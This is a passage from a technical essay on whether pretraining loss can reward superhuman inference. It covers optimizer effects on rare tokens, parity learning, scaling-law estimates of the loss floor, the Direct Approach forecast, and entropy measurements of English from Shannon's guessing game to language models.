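That calculation assumes that the effect of each update lasts, which it may not in a small network. Huang and colleagues found that models learned a task less well from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one example per batch, although the total was the same. Small models learned something from each group of examples, but updates from ordinary text overwrote most of it before the next group arrived. The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would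 have improved the task, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. In a 20-million-parameter model, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. With 1 billion parameters it was almost exactly zero, so updates from ordinary text left the task's weights largely unchanged.

Developers rarely apply the raw gradient, either. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients can move about as far as one with large ones. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the target tokens by frequency. Plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. In a simplified setting, they proved that under gradient descent the loss on a word of frequency π falls in proportion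 to 1/(πt), where t is training time, so a word 1,000 times rarer takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. If the optimizer uses only the sign of the gradient, which is roughly what Adam does, the speed doesn't depend on frequency.

In that setting each rare word has weights of its own. But a rare inference will often end in a common word, such as "fever", and use weights that ordinary tokens also use. Adam then divides by a typical gradient size set by the noise from those tokens, which shrinks the signal as much as the noise. In the worst case above, the ratio stays at 100 to 3,200. Adam's averages also cover only recent steps. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019) describes settings where a few batches give large and informative gradients whose influence soon dies out for this reason, and it constructs a simple problem on which Adam never reaches the best solution.

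Muon, a newer optimizer, treats the update to a weight matrix as a sum of separate directions and makes them all the same size. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model with each optimizer. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.57 nats with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. In a separate test of factual knowledge, models trained with either optimizer learned the common facts, but those trained with Muon did better on the rare ones. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) found the same advantage over Adam on rare tokens in simple children's stories, although Muon was also faster on the frequent tokens. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) found the advantage on rare groups of handwritten digits. How strongly pretraining favours rare material therefore depends partly on the optimizer,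 and a model that learns little from a corpus with one optimizer might learn more with another. These experiments all tested rare words, facts or images, so extending their results to rare reasoning is a guess.

### When partial progress earns nothing

Parity is the standard example of a task where a half-learned ability doesn't help, unlike the cases so far. Suppose each page lists 30 random bits and then a final bit, which is 1 if the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd. The positions are the same on every page, and a model that knew them would reduce its loss by 0.69 nats per page. If the positions are 2, 5 and 9, a model that uses 2, 5 and 8 has two of the three right, but its answer is no better than a coin toss, because bits 8 and 9 differ on half the pages.

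In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) bounded how much the gradient changes when the hidden positions change, since only that part of the gradient can help find them. If the positions could be any subset of d bits, the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most a constant divided by 2 to the power d. At 30 bits the divisor is over a billion. The bound applies to any network, whatever its depth or width. In their experiments, networks made no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits.

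*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result from parities to any class of nearly pairwise independent targets, unless the inputs are carefully chosen. Christiano's game with the encrypted move is an extreme case of the same problem.

The outlook is better if only a few positions matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on up to 30 bits with two to four relevant positions, and found settings in which each kind solved the task within 100,000 steps. The loss stayed flat for most of the training and then dropped suddenly. The gradient was slightly different for the relevant positions from the start, and training slowly amplified the difference long before it affected the loss. If the networks had been guessing at random, some runs would have finished far ahead of the others, but none did in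 a million trials. A model can therefore be learning while its loss is flat.

The difference is very faint, however. In the simplest case Barak and colleagues analysed, finding k positions among n takes roughly n^(k − 1) examples. That is 900 examples for three positions among 30, but about 2,000 trillion for ten positions among 50, which is well over a hundred times the number of tokens in the illustrative corpus. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even general parities can be learned in reasonable time with small batches and a specially prepared starting network. So gradient descent can learn the task in principle, but a language model doesn't start from weights built for it.

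Breaking a task into steps restores the partial credit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to predict whether an odd or even number of lines sloped downwards in a set of pictures. As the number of pictures grew, a network trained only on the final answer stopped making progress, while one also trained on the slope of each line learned quickly.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the next token in sequences containing 50 bits and their parity. Some sequences gave only the answer, and the others included the running parity after every bit. The model quickly learned to produce the running parities correctly, but it never learned to give the answer in one step, even after about ten million sequences. Its most likely output was a full, correct calculation when three quarters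 of the sequences included the running parities, but an immediate guess when only a quarter did. The researchers attributed the one-step failure to too few samples, since a network of that size can represent the function.

Some text on the web breaks difficult inferences into steps. When a textbook works through a proof, each line is a separate target, so a model can learn the steps one at a time. But worked steps mostly exist for inferences that people already know how to make. For an inference that no one has made, the corpus contains at best the outcome, and the model has to learn the inference from whatever partial credit it gets for predicting that outcome.

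The amount of gradient a rare, difficult token contributes probably varies a lot. The bat farmer's fever rewards partial skill, but factoring a product of two eight-digit primes is probably closer to parity, since an almost correct divisor is no use. The theorems concern targets picked at random from a huge class, unlike real text, so we can't tell from them which hard tokens in real text resemble the fever and which resemble parity.

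No theorem gives the frequency of such tokens, and the results of the illustrative example depend heavily on it. If the inference comes up at one token in 100 million instead of one in 100,000, the corpus holds 150,000 examples and the ability accounts for 0.00003 percent of the reducible loss. In the worst case for noise, the random pushes still outweigh the aligned ones by about 25 to 1 at the end of the run. Theorists often assume that the frequencies of skills follow a power law, but only measurement can show where on that curve an inference beyond human ability would lie.

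## Estimates of the loss floor from scaling-law fits

Anyone with a model's weights can measure its loss, but nobody can observe the floor, so the reducible part of the loss has to be estimated. Arora and Goyal conclude that this estimate requires human judgement of the text. Scaling-law fits are an attempt to avoid relying on that judgement. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record how the loss falls, and extrapolate to a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data. The loss remaining at that limit is the fitted floor.

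### Extrapolating to an unlimited model

Suppose three models have losses of 2.60, 2.20 and 2.00 nats per token. Each has ten times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as the last, and all had more than enough training data. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 nats and the second by 0.20. If each further increase lowers it by half as much as the one before, the remaining reductions are 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. They add up to 0.20, so the floor is 1.80 nats per token.

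The extrapolation magnifies small errors in the measured losses. If the largest model's loss had been 2.02 instead of 2.00, the two reductions in loss would have been 0.40 and 0.18. Each reduction would then be 45 percent of the one before, the remaining reductions would total only 0.15, and the estimated floor would be 1.87 instead of 1.80.

Savings that shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase follow a power law. The usual formula has one such term for size and one for data:

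L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit estimates A, B, α and β together with the floor, E. In the invented example, the data term is zero and α is about 0.30, because 10^0.30 is about 2.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) motivates this form by splitting a model's loss into the loss of the best possible predictor, the extra loss of the best transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with N parameters, and the further loss from training on a finite number of tokens. The last two parts add up to the divergence term in the equation for expected loss. The split is exact, but the power laws for those two parts are an assumption. Theory suggested exponents of about 0.5 in simple cases, while the fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data.

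### How the constant entered the formula

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) sketches a learning curve in which error falls as a power law of the amount of data and then flattens at a floor, the "irreducible error region", for instance because some examples are mislabeled. The paper reports this flat region in toy problems but not in any real application.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fitted the loss with power laws that had no constant term. Such laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes, and the researchers saw no deviation from them at their largest sizes. They noted that the loss must eventually level off because language has non-zero entropy. Their law for efficiently trained models eventually predicts a lower loss than their law for the available data allows, and they conjectured that the loss where the two laws cross might roughly equal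 the entropy per token. But the crossing point was many orders of magnitude beyond any model they had trained, and small changes in the exponents moved it by a factor of ten either way.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted an explicit constant for the irreducible loss of images, video and other kinds of data, and found that the loss above it fell as a power law of the computing power used in training. Under assumptions about the limit of infinite data and computing power, it took the constant as an estimate of the data's entropy. For language it showed only the total loss, so it did not estimate the floor for text.

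### From 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. Their fit gave a loss floor of 1.69 nats per token, which they said should correspond to the entropy of natural text.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 training runs from the colours of the points in a published plot, to an accuracy of about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to these losses gave a floor of 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. The two floors differ by about four standard errors.

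Most of the visible misfit came from rounding. The 2022 paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source file gave 0.2849, and the difference changes the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. The rest came from the fitting program. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the program had averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before finding the best values.

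The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their results. Losses are in nats per token.

| Fit | Floor | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit, rounded as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 | 12.7% |
| 2022 fit, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.921 | 11.8% |
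| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 | 7.9% |

The fits give nearly the same total loss and size term. They differ in how much of the total more data would remove, because the refit moves about half of the data term into the floor. The earlier illustration of a rare inference used a reducible loss of 0.16 nats, which matches the refit.

The two formulas' predictions diverge at larger scale. For a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the unrounded 2022 fit predicts a loss of 1.81, just below the refit's floor of 1.82, while the refit predicts 1.89. A model with a loss clearly below 1.82 on new text from the same corpus, with the same tokenizer, would show that the refit's floor is too high. No such result can show that a floor is too low, since a better model may always be possible.

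The standard error of 0.03 also understates the uncertainty, because it describes only how much the estimated floor would vary with a different sample of training runs if the formula were correct. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that it may not be. When they fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their most efficient runs, the projections differed, which suggests curvature that their fit leaves out.

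### A floor for recent web text

The study of 45 checkpoints by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, whose calibration results were described earlier, also gives a new estimate of the loss floor. It uses several model families together and text recent enough that the models are unlikely to have trained on it. The researchers took 96 long English documents from an August 2026 web crawl, keeping only pages that mentioned a date from June to August and at most one page from each group of websites. They could not rule out that some pages were older or quoted older text. Each model saw up to 1,024 tokens of a document, and the first 64 served only as context. The researchers divided the loss by the number of bytes so they could compare models with different tokenizers.

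The fit used five model families: Pythia, two sets of DataDecide models trained on different corpora, Delphi, and Alibaba's Qwen models. For most sizes in the first four families, developers had trained the same model several times from different random starting points. For Qwen, the researchers paired models of similar size from two generations. This gave 28 groups, with models of up to about 15 billion parameters.

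Several models of one size make it possible to measure how much they disagree. The researchers pooled the predictions in each group by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then compared the pooled loss with the average loss of the members. The difference, which they call the spread, is zero if the models agree everywhere. Their formula gives the shared errors and the disagreement a power law each:

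loss = floor + shared error, A ÷ N^α + disagreement, c ÷ N^γ.

They fitted the spread first because it needs no assumption about the floor. They then fitted a single floor for all five families, letting each family have its own A and α, and got a best value of 0.317 nats per byte. To see how tightly the data constrained this value, they tried other floors, refitting the other parameters each time. Floors from 0.260 to 0.352 gave squared errors within about 26 percent of the lowest.

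The floor cannot exceed the lowest loss that a model has reached on unseen text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss of any model tested, 0.3337, so the researchers narrowed the range for the floor to 0.260–0.334. The next table uses this range to calculate the reducible share of the loss for five large base models from Chinese developers, none of which were in the fit.

| Base model | Loss, nats per byte | Reducible share at the best floor | Range |
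|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 20% | 16–34% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 13% | 9–29% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 10% | 5–26% |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 7% | 2–24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 5% | 0–22% |

The estimated reducible share of the strongest model's loss ranges from zero to more than a fifth. The zero comes from using that model's own loss as the upper limit on the floor. It would mean that no model could predict text better, which is very unlikely, and a slightly better model would disprove it. The range is narrower than the true uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe it as a sensitivity test, because it holds the spread curves fixed and ignores the choice of documents, the variation between training runs and any error in the formula.

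In one comparison, the study also uses an earlier estimate of 0.4365 nats per byte for the loss floor on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages from 2019. DeepSeek-V3-Base (0.430) and GLM-4.5-Base (0.417) both scored below that floor in the study's own measurements. The study's newer fit gives a floor of 0.385, with a range of 0.320 to 0.417, whose upper end is again the best measured loss. Older pages may have been in these models' training data, so part of the low loss on C4 could come from memory. Either way, a fitted floor can be too high by more than the difference in loss between one model generation and the next.

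### Where retrained models still disagree

Disagreement between models shows that some of their loss is reducible, because two different predictions for the same context cannot both match the true distribution. But it reveals only part of the reducible loss. Among the families with repeated training runs, disagreement between runs made up 5 to 15 percent of the reducible loss when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the highest floor in their range, and a lower floor makes the share smaller. At least 85 percent of the reducible loss therefore came from errors that retrained copies of a model share. That shared part includes the loss from anything no copy has learned, including any inference beyond human ability.

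To see where models keep disagreeing, the researchers also sorted the tokens of the recent documents into six groups by the entropy of OLMo-7B's predictions. They then measured disagreement in each group across Pythia models with 14 million to 405 million parameters. Disagreement fell with model size in every group, fastest on low-entropy tokens and slowest on high-entropy ones. High-entropy tokens therefore account for a growing share of the disagreement as models grow.

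The models' disagreement on uncertain tokens is evidence against the view that these tokens hold only noise, since models that had learned the true probabilities would agree. But it is weak evidence about hard reasoning. A model may be uncertain because the token depends on a difficult inference or because many words would fit, and in the second case two models can still disagree about how often writers choose each word. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat entropy as a stand-in for difficulty and do not claim to separate the two cases. The Pythia models they used were also far smaller than current systems.

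### Why the constant is hard to pin down

In a scaling-law fit, smaller exponents can offset a lower floor, as the Delphi models show. Their average loss fell from 0.665 nats per byte at 447 million parameters to 0.446 at 9.7 billion. A power law with a floor of 0.260 and an exponent of 0.25 passes through both points, and so does one with a floor of 0.334 and an exponent of 0.35. For the model with 2.5 billion parameters, the two curves predict 0.521 and 0.514. The measured value is 0.520, which favours the lower floor, but the measured losses don't fall smoothly enough to rely on a difference of 0.007. Going from 1.9 to 2.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.011, while the smaller step from 2.5 to 2.9 billion lowered it by 0.015. At a trillion parameters, the curves predict 0.318 and 0.356, a gap about five times as large as the one at 2.5 billion.

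Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared a single power law for the whole reducible loss with separate laws for the shared error and the disagreement. Both predicted the measured losses about equally well, including those of models left out of the fit, but they gave different size exponents. A good fit within the measured range is therefore weak evidence for the value the formula gives at infinite size.

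Floors from different studies also apply to different kinds of text, some of which are more predictable than others. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on C4 and on computer code with the same tokenizer. The losses they plotted were all above 2 nats per token for C4 and all below 1 for code. Their floor of 1.69 is higher than every loss on code, so it can only apply to their particular mixture of sources. The recent web documents and C4 are both English web prose, yet their fitted floors differ by about a fifth.

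The floor also depends on the length of the context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that conditioning on more text never increases entropy, so a model that sees only the last 512 tokens has a floor at least as high as one that sees the last 32,000. In a detective novel, the shorter window might leave out the clue that identifies the murderer.

Converting between units adds further uncertainty. If the tokens in the 2022 study averaged 3.8 to 4.3 bytes, as with the English tokenizers described earlier, its floor of 1.69 nats per token would be roughly 0.39 to 0.45 nats per byte. That is well above the floor of 0.317 nats per byte fitted on recent text, and above the best models' losses on that text. But the corpora differ, so the comparison does not show that either floor is wrong.

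### Skills that no model in the fit has learned

A fitted floor also includes the loss from any ability that none of the fitted models had begun to learn. If that ability would lower the loss by h nats per token, every measured loss includes the same h, whatever the model's size, and the fit returns E + h instead of the true floor E. The measured losses don't distinguish a token that is a random choice of synonym from one that a model a thousand times larger could predict.

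*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) shows how this can happen in a different kind of network, one trained to compress and then reconstruct the internal activity of a language model. A large enough network can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected a floor of zero, but the formula fitted much worse without a constant. They suggested that the activity mixes components with different amounts of structure, and that the loss on the least structured ones falls very slowly with size. The loss had an exponent of 0.04 on pure random noise, compared with about 0.26 on similar activity from the language model GPT-2 small. At those rates, a tenfold increase in size would remove about 9 percent of the loss on noise and 45 percent of the loss on GPT-2 small's activity. Over a limited range of sizes, a loss that falls as slowly as the one on noise is hard to distinguish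 from a constant.

Superhuman inference might fall into this category, since it may need much larger models than those in the fits. It might also lower the average loss too little for any fit to detect. In the earlier illustration, the ability to make an inference that comes up at one token in 100,000 lowers the average loss by 0.00005 nats. Epoch's standard error on the floor is 600 times as large. A hundred such abilities together would lower the loss by 0.005 nats, a sixth of that error.

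The reducible share therefore gives little support to either side. A large share does not have to involve superhuman inference, and a share near zero could still leave out abilities that the fit has counted as noise. In models like those above, though, the fits limit any training reward for superhuman inference to a total of a few tenths of a nat per token, unless the fitted floor includes much more reducible loss.

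### The Direct Approach

In 2023, researchers at Epoch used the reducible loss to forecast AI capabilities. Their method, the Direct Approach, estimates how much computing power would be enough to train a model whose text nobody could tell from a person's. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch used the 2022 fit this way to put an upper bound on the computing power needed for models that can replace human researchers.

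The method relies on the fact that the reducible loss also measures how quickly an ideal judge could tell a person's writing from the model's. The judge knows the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q. Each token y changes the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote the passage by log [p(y) ÷ q(y)]. If a person did write it, the average change per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the reducible loss. Starting from even odds, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1. With the reducible losses in the Chinchilla table, that takes about 19 tokens under the printed 2022 fit and about 29 under the refit.

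The lower a model's reducible loss, the more text it can write before an ideal judge can tell it from a human. To keep the judge's odds below 100 to 1 over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, a model needs a reducible loss of 0.00046 nats per token. The scaling law then gives the size and data required. Human readers need more text than the ideal judge to tell the difference, so the method lowers the requirement to account for this. The argument is that a model can do a researcher's work if it can write whole papers that nobody can distinguish from the researcher's. Since a model might do that work without imitating anyone, the estimate is meant as an upper bound on the size and data needed.

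The estimate is very sensitive to the exponents. If the size term and the data term each supply half of the 0.00046 nats, the refit requires about 10^19 training tokens, and the unrounded 2022 fit requires over 800 times as many. Even 10^19 tokens is about 700,000 times the size of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and no data near that size supports the formula.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes the reducible loss falls to zero as models grow, but the formula only makes the loss fall to E. If E is 0.03 nats above the true entropy, which is one standard error in Epoch's refit, an infinitely large model would still lose 0.03 nats per token more than a perfect predictor. The ideal judge would recognise the model's text after about 150 tokens. No amount of computing power would then satisfy the test, so the method would not give an upper bound.

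Another objection is that research papers are a small part of a web corpus, so a model could have a very low divergence on the whole corpus while its papers were still easy to recognise as machine-written. Even a model that reproduced the distribution of biology papers perfectly would not be doing the research, because it would write plausible results for experiments that nobody had carried out.

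Passing the test can also require more than human ability. On Yudkowsky's page of products and their prime factors, a human reader who cannot factor the products would accept wrong factors that looked reasonable, but the ideal judge would reject them. A model therefore has to factor every product to reduce its divergence on that page to zero. Because a model's writing could seem human to any human reader while the model still had reducible loss, a positive reducible loss does not show that the model falls short of people.

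## Measuring the entropy of text with human guessers and language models

Estimating the loss floor by curve fitting means extending a formula far beyond any model in the fit. A more direct method, which needs no such formula, is to have a person or a program predict a text piece by piece. The average loss is an upper bound on the text's entropy, because expected loss equals entropy plus a divergence that is never negative.

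### Shannon's guessing game

In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* by having a person guess an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time, given the text so far. There were 27 possible symbols, the letters and the space. The person guessed each symbol until they got it right, and the experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser got 79 right the first time and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

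The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. Shannon imagined an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order. If the next number on the list is 3, the twin's third guess is the right letter, and the twin can rebuild the whole passage this way. The entropy of the text therefore can't exceed the entropy of the guess numbers, which is low because most of them are 1.

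Guess numbers do not show how sure the guesser was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second and third 10 percent each. Perhaps every letter has three candidates with exactly those probabilities, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits per letter. Or perhaps 70 percent of letters are certain and the rest are three-way ties, which produces the same guess numbers but an entropy of only 0.48 bits. Shannon proved that these two extremes are the limits for an ideal predictor. If q(i) is the share of letters found on guess i,

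Σ i × [q(i) − q(i+1)] × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ q(i) × log₂ q(i).

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples of 15 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and ran a similar test with 100 letters of context. The guesser could consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. The first row of the table comes from letter frequencies alone.

| Letters of context | Right on first guess | Lower bound, bits per letter | Upper bound, bits per letter |
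|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The figures are noisy because each row has only 100 samples. For example, the upper bound rose from 2.2 bits with five letters of context to 2.8 with six, although more context cannot raise the entropy.

The lower bound has a more serious weakness, because people are not ideal predictors. Shannon thought, from rough calculations, that the slack in the formula more than made up for human mistakes, which may be true of ordinary prose but isn't true in general. For example, if a page announces the digits of pi from the millionth onwards and then prints them, the entropy of the digits is zero. A person without a computer would guess them no better than chance, and the formula would give a "lower bound" of 3.32 bits per digit.

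The computer scientist Mahoney measured the gap between the bounds by simulating the game with a compression program, whose actual loss can be calculated from the size of the compressed file. On an input of about 731,000 characters, the formulas gave bounds of 1.42 and 2.45 bits per character, and the program's loss was 2.06. If human guessers resemble the program, the loss in Shannon's last row would be about 1 bit per letter.

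### Betting on the next letter

More text doesn't generally close the gap between the bounds, because the guess numbers leave out how confident the guesser was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, measured that confidence by having people bet on the next symbol at 27-for-1 odds. The player divides all of their capital among the 27 symbols and receives 27 times whatever they staked on the symbol that comes next. A player who put half on the right letter would multiply their capital by 13.5. The estimate for that letter is log₂ 27 − log₂ 13.5 = 1 bit, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction staked. The player's final capital therefore gives the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining lowers. A theorem in Debowski (2018) shows that over a long enough text this estimate does not fall below the entropy per character.

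Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the same biography, spending about five hours each. The average player had a loss of 1.59 bits per character and the best had 1.29. Pooling all twelve sets of bets gave 1.25. Kontoyiannis summarises the results as 1.25 to 1.35 bits, near the top of Shannon's range. The loss depends on calibration as well as knowledge, so a player who knows the language well but bets too much on the most likely characters will have a high loss.

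### Longer contexts keep lowering the loss

A language model can play the same game on far more text than a person can. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) used three published models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. They averaged the loss at each position across 30,000 web pages from C4, all at least 4,096 tokens long. Their own model could only handle 2,048 tokens.

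At 100 characters of context, the losses were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The three published models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, although they had differed considerably below 100. The home-trained model was a little worse but showed the same pattern. Shannon had written that structure across paragraphs and chapters might make English more predictable than his 100-letter test suggested.

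About half of the decline came from a growing group of tokens that the models predicted with near certainty. The rest came from a gradual fall in uncertainty on the other tokens. The near-certain tokens did not appear at short context lengths, so spelling and grammar don't explain them. Scheibner and colleagues did not sort these tokens by type, but many are probably names, phrases and headings that had already appeared on the page.

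The researchers also detected long-range structure in the text without a model, by counting pairs of characters a fixed distance apart. In C4, one character still gave a little information about another several thousand characters away. The effect was weaker in Wikipedia and faded faster beyond about 1,000 characters.

Two mechanisms could explain the falling loss. Later words may depend directly on particular earlier ones, as when a name recurs. Or the page may share some hidden property, such as its topic or the kind of person writing, which a model can estimate more accurately as it reads. The second mechanism matches the earlier argument that a model can slightly reduce its loss on ordinary tokens by working out who wrote them. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a hidden property alone could explain the data only if the text had less than half a bit of entropy per character once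 that property was known.

On poems from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, OLMo 2 had a much higher loss than on web pages or Wikipedia, and the loss seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether this comes from poetry itself or from how much similar text the model had seen in training. The C4 result also needs caution because every sample began near the start of its page. A token with a long context was therefore also late in a long document, where lists and repeated notices may be easier to predict. Scoring the same tokens with short and long contexts would separate the effect of context length from the effect of position in the document.

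Many tokens that seem random given a short context may therefore be predictable given a longer one, like the murderer's name in the detective novel. Often this takes only recall of the earlier text, not deduction. Suppose a court report names a witness, Halvorsen, in its second paragraph and again forty paragraphs later. A model's loss on the second "Halvorsen" may be 15 bits if its context covers only the last thirty paragraphs, and almost zero if it covers the whole report.

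In the extreme case, the entropy per character would have no floor above zero. Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's results and argued that the entropy per character falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length, so quadrupling the context would halve it. The measurements by Scheibner and colleagues are compatible with an entropy that eventually vanishes, but the loss falls far more slowly than Hilberg's rule predicts. A model with a fixed context window would have a positive floor whether or not the entropy vanishes.

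In the same study, the home-trained model's loss at short context lengths came close to its final value early in training, while its loss at long ones fell much more slowly. If training stopped early, long-range structure would therefore look more like noise than it is.

### Why the figures don't line up

Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured the loss of Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories posted on Reddit. They plotted each story's total loss against its length, and the best-fit line had a slope of 2.56 nats per token. They consider this consistent with Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character, assuming 3 to 4 characters per token.

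The estimate in bits per character depends on the average token length. A loss of 2.56 nats per token is 3.69 bits, or 1.23 bits per character with 3-character tokens and 0.92 with 4-character tokens. It would be 0.77 at the 4.79 characters per token that Scheibner and colleagues found for OLMo 2 on C4. The comparison with Shannon also involves different alphabets, because the stories contain capitals and punctuation and his text did not.

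The kind of writing matters at least as much. Zhong and colleagues had language models divide texts into chunks of meaning, then divide each chunk repeatedly, down to small groups of words. They compared the results with random divisions into at most K pieces at each step. The best match was K = 2 for machine-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories by people, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry, and the losses of language models rose in a similar order. For K = 4, the random divisions have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the measured 2.56. The researchers suggest that the hierarchy of ideas in a text accounts for much of its entropy. The similar order of K and loss across genres gives this some support. The match between 2.5 and 2.56 is weaker evidence, because the calculation counts ways of dividing a text and ignores which words fill the pieces.

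The next table gives the estimates in the same unit. The last row is the lowest loss that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, 0.334 nats per byte, converted to bits.

| Predictor | Text | Context | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guesser | Biography, letters and spaces only | 100 letters | 0.6–1.3 |
| Cover and King's players, pooled | Same biography | The book up to that point | 1.25 |
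| Llama-3.3-70B, from Zhong and colleagues | Reddit fiction | Up to about 2,500 tokens | 0.92–1.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Web pages from 2026 | Up to 1,024 tokens | 0.48 |

DeepSeek's loss is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character, so that figure is not a floor for English in general. This doesn't contradict Shannon's estimate, which was for a different text and only 100 letters of context. The table also can't show that DeepSeek's model predicts better than Llama, because the two weren't scored on the same passages, and web pages may be easier to predict than fiction.

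### People against models on the same text

For several years the most quoted figure for human prediction was a perplexity of 12 per word. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a predictor with a perplexity of 12 does as well as one choosing among 12 equally likely words. Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) estimated this figure in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* from people's judgments of machine-written text, not from their predictions. They gave 24 language models the first eight words of each of 400 newspaper sentences and had 288 people judge whether the completions looked human. Each model's score was the number of completions rated clearly human divided by the number rated clearly not. The best model scored 3.51, with a perplexity of 33.6, and the original sentences scored 7.95. The researchers fitted a curve relating the models' scores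 to their perplexities and extended it to a score of 7.95, which corresponded to a perplexity of 12.

Shen and colleagues noted that Shannon's lower bound implies nearly the same perplexity, 11.8. But that bound describes an ideal predictor, and his upper bound of 1.3 bits would give about 142 under the same assumptions.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) criticised the long extrapolation and compared people with models directly. Their 60 players, who were staff and advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group, read web text and guessed each next token. They got 29 percent of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56 percent right on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses,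 which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the format, because people don't naturally divide text the way a tokenizer does. The players came considerably closer to the models on tokens that were whole words, but Shlegeris and colleagues could not tell how much of this narrowing was due to tokenization. Limiting the comparison to whole words also removed many rare names, where a model's broad training data helps most.

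A second game estimated human loss. People can't practically write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so each of 54 players saw two candidates, the true next token and one that GPT-2 small had generated, and said how likely each was. In principle, comparing the true token with every alternative is enough to calculate its probability. If a player thinks "delicious" is four times as likely as "bland" and "expensive" is twice as likely as "bland", and nothing else is possible, "bland" has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 2), or one in seven. In practice, the researchers sampled about ten alternatives per prompt and weighted them to represent the full vocabulary. By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

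This result is less secure than the accuracy result. It is based on only 120 prompts and on the assumption that all players have the same probabilities, and players could choose from only eleven answers, ranging from 1 to 99 percent. Some players also found the scoring confusing. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat small or medium-sized models with enough practice, but that even the best people would very probably lose to much larger ones.

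### What models gained by passing people

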